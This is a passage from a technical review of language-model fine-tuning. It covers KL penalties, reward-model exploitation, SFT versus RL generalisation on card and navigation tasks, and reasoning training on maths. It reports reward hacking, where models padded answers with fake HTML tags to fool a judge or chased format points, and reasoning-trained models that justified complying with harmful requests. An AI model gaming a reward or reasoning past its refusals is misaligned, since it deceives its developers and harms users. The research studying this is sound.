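Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. Scores looked light-tailed for ordinary sampled text and for most of their other samples. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These two models therefore couldn't be exploited for high reward at low divergence, though other reward models might be. Putting an upper limit on the reward rules out this exploit.

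### Other ways to hedge against errors

One way to address these weaknesses is to use a penalty that grows faster. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability, so making a rare response a thousand times more common adds only 6.9 to its log-ratio. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the ratio itself. If rewards run from 0 to R, the optimum under KL can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the chi-squared term lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

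They illustrate the difference with a case in which the data don't show which of two rare responses is good. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.5. An excellent response, with a true reward of 1, and a bad response, with a true reward of 0, each have a starting probability of 0.05. All other responses also have a true reward of 0. By chance, no comparison includes the excellent or the bad response, and the reward model ranks the bad one above the excellent one. At β = 0.1, the results are:

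| | Safe response | Bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| KL penalty | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

A larger β would prevent the KL version's failure here. At β = 0.5, its average true reward is about 0.34. But a larger β also holds the model back where the reward is right, and Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems no β gives DPO a good balance, while their method does well. A model trained with their method is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that the data cover properly. The guarantee doesn't help the model find the excellent response, because the data contain no information about it.

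A second approach corrects the reward instead of limiting how far the model drifts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the KL penalty, which restricts the policies a model can reach, as a safeguard that can be useful but isn't essential to RLHF. They assume that the reward scores may be off by a limited amount, and look for the policy that would fall least short of the best available policy if the errors were as damaging as that limit allows. In training, this becomes a bonus for high-scoring responses that the model rarely gives, which keeps it from putting all its probability on one response.

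In a test on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this method reached a peak score of 1.43 on a second reward model not used in training, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more cautious method, which guarded against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest loss, scored only 0.79, so too much caution about the reward can hurt performance as much as too strong a penalty.

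### Rewards that a program can check

All these dangers come from a reward that gets less accurate as the model moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution doesn't degrade in that way. It gives a correct answer a 1 however unusual the text around it. For such tasks the case for a penalty is much weaker, and the penalty still slows learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that developers have generally removed it to let the model move further from its starting point. Together with Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, they document these choices:

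| Model or recipe | Training | Penalty towards the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | DPO on preference pairs | β = 0.1 |
| Tülu 2 | DPO on preference pairs | β = 0.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | PPO with rule-based rewards | none |
| DAPO (2025) | large-scale RL for reasoning | none |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | RL with rule-based rewards | none |
| Olmo (2025) | RL with rule-based rewards | none |
| Kimi (2025) | RL | kept, for stable training |

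Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO are open recipes for training models to reason, and the last three rows are families of open-weight models. The split matches the source of the reward more closely than the date.

Ackermann and colleagues tested how much the source of the reward matters. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, once with rewards from a rule-based check and once with rewards from another small language model. This judge could see the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The figures are percentage accuracy on test problems.

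| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule-based check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model fell to 1.9 percent without a penalty, far below where it started, and reached 55.5 percent with one. Ackermann and colleagues saw unregularised models fill their answers with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to score those answers too highly.

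Training with rule-based rewards can also go wrong without regularisation. The reward on GSM8K included points for the right format, and without regularisation the smaller model learned to earn those easier points at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps of a run without a penalty. It then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest questions kept rising slowly.

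### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. They introduced these resets to stop the penalty from dominating the reward late in a long run. In theory, resets are just a way of lowering β, as the earlier ten-round example showed.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets and lowering β are not interchangeable in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts against a proxy reward model and had a gold reward model compare the summaries with reference summaries. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate from 62.2 percent to 78.1 percent. No lower value of β that they tried matched this. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but they made no real difference to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which won 82.5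 percent of comparisons without them. In DPO, resets changed results by less than two points either way.

If the end point is the same in theory, the benefit of resets has to come from how training reaches it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the gradient, which grew sharply after each reset as the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient slowly shrank, and the proxy became more accurate on the model's current responses. The resets worked well only if training continued after the reward stopped rising.

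A large gradient means that a small change in the parameters would change the average reward a lot. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. The argument for it is that sharp peaks in the reward are often mistakes, because if two nearly identical responses get very different scores, the proxy is probably wrong about one of them. The method needs a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters, which raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds in a run where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

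On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this method had a higher win rate against reference answers than either alternative. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences and also judged the results.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL with KL penalty and resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
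| RL with gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here resets were no better overall than an ordinary penalty. The models in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and the theory fits language only loosely. In maths, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a sharp change in reward may be correct. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy could be wrong across broad, flat regions, and the method might lead the model into them.

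### Choosing a setting

The most useful measurement is how quality changes with drift. A developer can train with several values of β, save checkpoints early and often, and estimate KL(tuned‖start) for each checkpoint on newly sampled responses. Human raters, or a judge not used in training, then score the same responses. Plotting those scores against √KL shows whether quality is still rising, near its peak or past it. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, evaluating only at the end of the first epoch would often have missed the best checkpoint.

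Training statistics are a poor guide to how strongly to hold a model back. In the same DPO and SLiC runs, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones had much connection with the quality of its summaries. The proxy score in RL is no better, because it rises both before and after quality peaks. Many developers adjust β during a run to keep KL near a target, which makes the drift predictable, but they still have to choose the target. More preference data justifies a higher target, though Aouad and colleagues estimate that doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats.

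Two warning signs are easier to measure because they need no new judgements of quality. One is the size of the gradient, which rose in the judge experiment just as the model began to exploit the judge. The other is response length. Rafailov and colleagues checked how well a response's length alone predicted the change in its log probability. The link was strongest in the smallest model and in models under a tight KL limit. When a model has little room to change, it seems to learn mainly the simplest feature that the preference data reward, so a model with a low KL may still have mainly learned to write longer answers.

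## Memorising examples or learning the rule

A model can take shortcuts in SFT too. If every example of a task follows the same rule, the model can learn to give correct answers without reading the rule. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argued that SFT makes a model memorise its training data, while RL teaches it rules that carry over to new variants of a task.

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" defines memorisation as a model's capacity to produce "near-exact copies of training examples" when prompted. However, its experiments measure how well the model performs when a task is changed after training, not whether it produces such copies.

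### Two tasks with a changed rule

In the first task, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The training prompts include the rule that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, which the test prompts replace with a rule that they count as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, a correct answer in training is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1). Under the new rule that formula is wrong because the king counts as 13, but (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 works.

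The second task is to follow walking directions through a city. In training, the model turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test, it has to use relative directions, such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts images, with SFT. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card hands solved and the percentage of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rule.

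| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In text navigation, the model could already use relative directions before the extra SFT, but afterwards it almost never did. RL's gain of 3.5 points on the text version of the card game is weaker evidence. Later experiments with the same game used 234 test hands, and on a test of that size the gain would be eight hands, which could easily be chance. SFT's loss of 8.1 points would be 19 hands, which is unlikely to be chance.

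RL also had help that SFT lacked. A program called a verifier checked each answer and gave the model feedback on its errors, and the model could then try again, up to five times per hand. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in RL but kept the amount of computation the same, the gain under the new rule was 0.48 points with one attempt and 5.99 with ten.

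Each SFT example contained a single correct answer and no feedback. To find out whether this caused the failure, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on card-game examples that included mistakes and verifier messages. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data. But the new examples varied only the attempts and not the rule, so the model could still fit them without reading the rule.

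In another set of tests, the rule stayed the same and the images changed. After training on black cards, the RL model's score on red cards rose from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7 percent. After training on routes in New York, the RL model completed 14 of 18 routes in cities around the world, compared with 3 before training and 2 after SFT. Ignoring a stated rule can't explain these results. Memorisation may not explain the card result either, because the SFT model scored poorly on card images even under training conditions. In ten further runs with different settings, its score never exceeded about 30 percent.

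### Recall, arithmetic or habit

Success under the original rule doesn't prove that a model can do the arithmetic. When face cards count as 10, a hand is four numbers from 1 to 10, which gives only 715 combinations if order doesn't matter. The full training set for the game has 800,000 demonstrations, so a model could in principle store an answer for every hand.

Failure under the new rule could also have several causes. The model may have memorised answers. It may calculate well but still count every king as 10. Or it may count the king as 13 but make mistakes with numbers it never worked with in training. The test prompts printed in the paper's appendix complicate this further, because they state the new rule and then repeat the old one when describing the answer format, though this may be only an error in the figures.

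Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested for the habit by giving the model a prompt with a new rule but marking its answers by the old one. A model that ignores the prompt and keeps following the old rule passes this "fake" test, while one that has lost the underlying skill fails it.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first trained on 10,000 card hands with answers only. It then solved 71 percent of hands under the training rule and none when the prompt said that face cards count as 5. It scored 68 percent on the fake test, so it was still applying the training rule almost as well as before.

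The result was just as clear in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Lin and colleagues trained models with the commands up, down, left and right, then renamed the commands in the prompt to numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B both scored zero. When the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old words, they solved 90 and 93 percent of the puzzles, which means they were still answering with the old words.

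Qwen behaved differently in the card game. It solved 61 percent of hands under the training rule, 23 percent when face cards counted as 5, and 1 percent on the fake test. So it had not simply kept playing by the old rule, and something else must explain its failure.

In the other cases, the models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed, so "memorisation" in the sense of copying is the wrong word. RL on a single rule doesn't reward reading that rule either, since a model that always assumes 10 earns full marks. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, RL probably preserved an existing ability to follow new instructions that further SFT weakened.

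### Better demonstrations

If the habit comes from a rule that never changes, varying the rule during SFT should prevent it. Lin and colleagues trained models on card hands with several values for the face cards, always stated in the prompt. In Sokoban, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained them in each example. They kept the same loss function. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a related earlier method, PAFT, which varies the wording of prompts so that a model depends less on any one wording.

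They also tried demonstrations that included a chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to an answer. The table shows the percentage of hands that Llama solved. Only the last three tests require more than the arithmetic used in the training hands.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
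| SFT, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, both changes | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Varying the rules taught the model to read them, but it hardly helped on Chu and colleagues' own test, where face cards count as 11 to 13. Written reasoning was the deciding factor on that test, which also requires arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

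Sokoban required both written reasoning and varied commands in training. With written reasoning alone, Llama solved 21 to 43 percent of puzzles with renamed commands, compared with 95 percent or more with both. Larger jumps in difficulty remained hard for the best SFT models, which solved 23 to 29 percent of five-card hands and 30 to 40 percent of Sokoban puzzles with a larger grid and a second box.

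A KL penalty towards the starting model was a poor substitute. In the card game, Llama scored zero when face cards counted as 5 under the two weaker penalties. The strongest penalty raised that score to 5 percent but cut the score under the training rule from 71 to 10 percent. The penalty worked better in Sokoban, where Llama solved 77 percent of puzzles with arbitrary symbols under the strongest penalty. However, it solved only 9 percent with letters, and its score with the original commands dropped from 92 to 78 percent.

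Two features of the study make SFT look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. First, the reasoning demonstrations were correct responses from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had already trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT model may have learned something that came from RL. Second, they chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including those with new rules. A developer couldn't do this without knowing which changes the model will face.

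### An early peak

The choice of checkpoint matters because SFT damages performance under the new rule only later in training. An early draft of *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tracks two models through SFT and then RL on the text version of the card game. Llama-3.2-11B reached 17.5 percent under the new rule early in SFT and fell to 9.0 percent by the end, then rose to 15.4 percent after RL, which recovered three-quarters of the loss. Qwen2.5-7B went from 19.7 to 17.1 percent and back to 19.7 percent, a change of only six hands out of 234.

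*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study, explains the peak by two overlapping processes. ("OOD", or out-of-distribution, describes test cases that differ in kind from the training cases.) Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. After that it converted face cards to 11, 12 and 13 less and less reliably, but its arithmetic was improving, so when it did read the cards correctly it was more likely to find a formula. The better arithmetic outweighed the misread cards until about checkpoint 140, after which the misread cards had the larger effect. Performance under the training rule kept improving, so a developer who tested only that rule would miss the decline.

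Jin and colleagues then started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. These are some of the results for Qwen, in percent of hands solved:

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

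Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the full series has a clear pattern. RL raised the score under the new rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the five between 1,200 and 1,600. From checkpoint 1,300, RL lowered the score by more than half. Evidently, RL on a single fixed rule can damage performance under other rules as well as improve it.

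For Llama, RL helped only between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40 to 80 percent of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the reward, because RL needs both successes and failures to learn from. Chu and colleagues had found both limits earlier. Without any SFT, their Llama model rambled or wrote Python code instead of answering, and RL didn't help. RL also failed to restore a navigation model whose score under the new rule had fallen below 1 percent because of SFT.

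The best SFT checkpoint generally scored at least as well as the models that went on to RL, and Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores lost ability but doesn't create it. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because they chose the peak using scores on the new-rule test, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Scores at checkpoints near the peak ranged from 13.3 to 17.5 percent. Stopping SFT early may still be useful when RL comes next. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL, and notes that the best model after SFT isn't necessarily the best one to start RL from.

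### Rotation in the weights

Both studies also looked for the cause inside the models. A model stores most of its parameters in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and each pair has a strength, called a singular value. Fine-tuning rotated the directions but barely changed the strengths.

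Jin and colleagues tested whether the strengths or the directions mattered by taking models from the end of SFT and restoring each from the earlier, better checkpoint. Restoring the strengths made almost no difference, but restoring the directions changed performance under both rules. In Llama, restoring the directions in the first ten or last five layers recovered some of the lost ability under the new rule, while the effect in Qwen was much smaller.

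This is weaker evidence for rotation than it seems. If training hardly changes the strengths, a matrix with its old directions and new strengths is almost the same as the old matrix. Restoring all the directions therefore mostly undoes the training, so we would expect it to undo the effects too. The amount of rotation also doesn't distinguish good training from bad, since SFT and RL rotated the directions by nearly the same angles in the matrix that Jin and colleagues plotted.

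A better test is to prevent some of the rotation during SFT. Blocking updates along the strongest directions raised the score under the new rule at checkpoint 800 from 6.0 to 11.5 percent, without lowering the score under the training rule. By checkpoint 1,200 the advantage had shrunk to three percentage points, or seven hands. The paper describes the method as preliminary.

### Separating the loss from the data

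Chu and colleagues' comparison can't establish that the SFT loss causes the failure, because their two kinds of training differed in more than the loss. The SFT model learned from one supplied correct answer per problem, while the RL model learned from feedback on its own attempts, including failures. When Lin and colleagues kept the SFT loss and changed only the demonstrations, most of the failure disappeared, so the loss alone is not enough to cause it. When training stops also matters, but much less. At its early peak, Jin and colleagues' Llama model solved only about one hand in six under the new rule, whereas the similar-sized model Lin and colleagues trained on written reasoning solved 86 percent.

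An experiment that isolates the effect of the loss would have to give SFT and RL the same responses to learn from. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with maths problems. In its main experiment, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in maths but scored lower on the general tests. However, RL sampled eight responses to each problem, so it trained on far more data.

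Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset. SFT nearly matched RL on the general tests when it used about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced. It matched RL when they added 98,000 incorrect solutions, which brought the total to the number RL had sampled. It scored higher than RL when 90 percent of the responses came from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from the larger Qwen3-14B. They suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare solution methods.

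Some of the differences on the general tests may have little to do with reasoning. After SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 10 percent. Such a low score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format. As in Lin and colleagues' study, the best SFT data also came mostly from a model already trained with RL. SFT on the responses of an RL-trained model can evidently match RL's generalisation, but neither study shows that SFT could do so without any earlier RL.

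## Evidence from training models to reason

Developers mostly use maths to train models to reason, because a program can check the final answer. They also want to know whether a model trained only on maths gets better at science or programming, and whether it can still follow ordinary instructions.

### Training on maths alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning on each problem, and they kept only solutions with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They then gave the models four maths tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as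 following instructions about format. These are the average scores in percent:

| Tests | Start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT's gain on other reasoning comes almost entirely from the planning test, where the starting model scored only 10.7 percent. Without that test, the average is 36.6 for the starting model, 37.5 after SFT and 46.2 after RL.

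RL also caused less drift than SFT. On IFEval, the test of following instructions, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without long reasoning. On maths problems, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained on long reasoning filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

Some of the lowest scores are probably due to wrongly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. One test asks for a yes or no answer about whether a text contains invented facts, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The SFT model scored 2.3 percent, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable yes or no. The starting model scored 35.7 percent, also below chance, so part of RL's gain may come from answering in the expected format.

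Huan and colleagues also compared published models. All nine SFT models had negative transfer to the tests that need little reasoning, while four of five RL models had positive transfer. But seven of the SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, while all the RL models started from raw ones, which had less of that ability to lose. One SFT model and one RL model started from the same raw model, and the SFT model still had negative transfer while the RL model had positive transfer.

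### The fall and the recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such SFT runs stop too early. They trained the same raw model on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B, again keeping only correct answers. They made eight passes over the data (640 training steps) and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is an American maths competition.

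| Step | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 |
| 160 (two passes) | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 |

After one pass, the model was much better at maths, slightly better at science and programming, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better at all four. In the paper's main results, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 44.1 to 63.3 percent.

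Response length helps explain the early fall. On GPQA-Diamond, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 by step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The model learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. On one geometry problem, the model from step 40 kept recognising that it was stuck, but it never tried a simpler approach and hit the 32,768-token limit without answering. The final model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, then found and corrected it by checking the result with another method.

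Ren and colleagues saw the same fall and recovery with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and with programming problems instead of maths. Scores for IBM's Granite also fell and recovered on most tests, but its IFEval score dropped from 55.2 to 42.3 percent and never returned to its starting level.

Early stopping explains only part of what Huan and colleagues found. After 1.5 passes of SFT, their model's programming score had dropped from 29.7 to 21.9 percent, whereas the model in the table was already better at programming than at the start between one and two passes. Differences in batch size, prompts or scoring may account for the rest. For example, Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring IFEval responses.

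More passes could help because the model sees each example repeatedly or simply because it trains for longer. To separate these explanations, Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 steps with small batches. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 61.7 percent on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8 and 48.0 percent. Repeating fewer examples therefore worked better than seeing more examples once, although eight passes over the full 20,000 examples, with larger batches, did better still.

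In the card game, by contrast, longer SFT made models worse under a new rule. This may be because short card answers that all follow one rule are easier to fit than long reasoning. Ren and colleagues did cause overfitting when they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and ran 16 passes over the data. Scores then fell on most tests, including maths.

### What the demonstrations contain

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data. One dataset had the same problems and final solutions but left out the exploratory reasoning. Another paired the same problems with short human-written solutions, some of which skipped steps. A third contained long reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The scores are for the 14-billion-parameter model, in percent:

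| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Maths, solutions only | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Maths, human solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown, a number game, nearly tripled the model's score on competition maths and improved its science and programming scores, though it slightly reduced its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Countdown involves no chemistry or geometry, so the model must have carried over the procedure of trying an approach, checking it and going back.

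Training on the human solutions made the model worse on all four tests. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the solutions, but the solutions were also written by people instead of a larger Qwen model. The larger model's text is probably closer to what a smaller Qwen model would write, so the human solutions may have contained more of the confident conflicts that Diao and colleagues linked to forgetting. Researchers who looked only at such data could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

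Weaker models gained much less from training on the same reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 22.0 to 33.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, but fell from 58.9 to 56.2 percent on a set of 500 maths problems and from 14.3 to 9.4 percent on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Its responses to the science questions still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training, close to the limit, so it often failed to finish. On a number theory problem, it found the right candidates early and then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times.

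Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two trained models assigned to the same demonstrations to see what the small model had failed to learn. The larger model's advantage was mostly on words that mark a change of direction, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model had learned many of the local calculations but was worse at predicting when to reconsider.

How much a model gains from training on Countdown depends on more than its size. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the larger Qwen model but started out weaker at maths. Training on Countdown raised its score on the 500 maths problems by less than one point, while training on maths reasoning raised it from 53.7 to 80.3 percent. A model may need to know some maths before better search habits can help.

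### The cost in safety

The reasoning that improved the 14-billion-parameter model also made it more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether it fully complied. They also searched the model's reasoning for phrases that justify complying, such as "for educational purposes".

| Training data | Fully complied | Justified going ahead |
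|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Maths, solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Maths, long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The long reasoning must have caused most of the damage, because both datasets had the same problems and final solutions, and neither was about harmful requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to persist through obstacles and to treat its own refusal as one of them. In their examples, the model first notes the danger, then gives reasons to answer anyway, and answers.

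This explanation is plausible but unproven. Long reasoning gives the model far more tokens to learn from, which may weaken refusals simply by moving the model further from its starting point. The count of justifications is also biased towards long responses, because it flags any response with more than two phrases from a list, and a longer response has more room for them. The list includes ordinary warnings about risk and legality.

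### RL forgets too

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with nearly the same maths problems and two starting models. One was the same raw Qwen model. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Qwen: start | SFT | RL | Gemma: start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
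| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| Safety (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

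RL on maths made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on Gemma. RL also lowered Qwen's score on the safety test by nearly eight points, so it can weaken refusals too. SFT usually did more damage, but on GPQA-Diamond Qwen gained more from SFT than from RL.

Some of the forgetting looks like a failure to stop after a correct answer. One prompt was a request for five facts about axolotls. The starting model made one correct tool call, which was all the test required. After RL, the model made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and called the tool again, so the scorer marked it wrong.

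There are two reasons to treat the SFT scores with caution. Cheng and colleagues stopped SFT after 1.5 passes through the training data, and results from Ren and colleagues suggest that this may be too early to judge it. They also limited responses on the tool-use and safety tests to 4,096 tokens, and a model that has just learned to reason at length may use all of them before it answers. Both SFT models scored zero on a science test with the same limit.

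Starting scores also differed between studies. On the planning test, the same raw Qwen model scored 10.7 percent in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3 percent in Cheng and colleagues', so much of the earlier gain in planning may have come from how the test was run.

Even the ranking in maths is unstable. These are the AIME 2024 scores that the three groups obtained from the same raw model:

| Study | SFT | RL |
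|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Ren and colleagues | 66.0 | 19.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 63.0 | 33.1 |

RL results ranged over 36 points with the same algorithm. Ren and colleagues warn that their comparison matched the number of updates but not the total computation, and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. SFT also had a stronger teacher, whereas RL had only correct answers. Comparing one SFT run with one RL run is therefore weak evidence about the methods in general.

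### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

To find out how RL changes the way a model solves problems, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both the raw Qwen model and the RL model. An OpenAI model described the main strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same one. The raw model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the RL model used 2.66. On one programming question, the raw model used three strategies, including binary search, while the RL model used binary search all 16 times.

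In 12.7 percent of its responses, the RL model used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, the starting model always compared every pair of positions directly, while the RL model used binary search 11 times out of 16.

Those strategies weren't necessarily new. If a model uses a strategy in one of every twenty responses, there is a 44 percent chance that a set of 16 responses won't include it. A second set of 16 responses from the starting model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7 percent should be compared with the share of such strategies in that second set.

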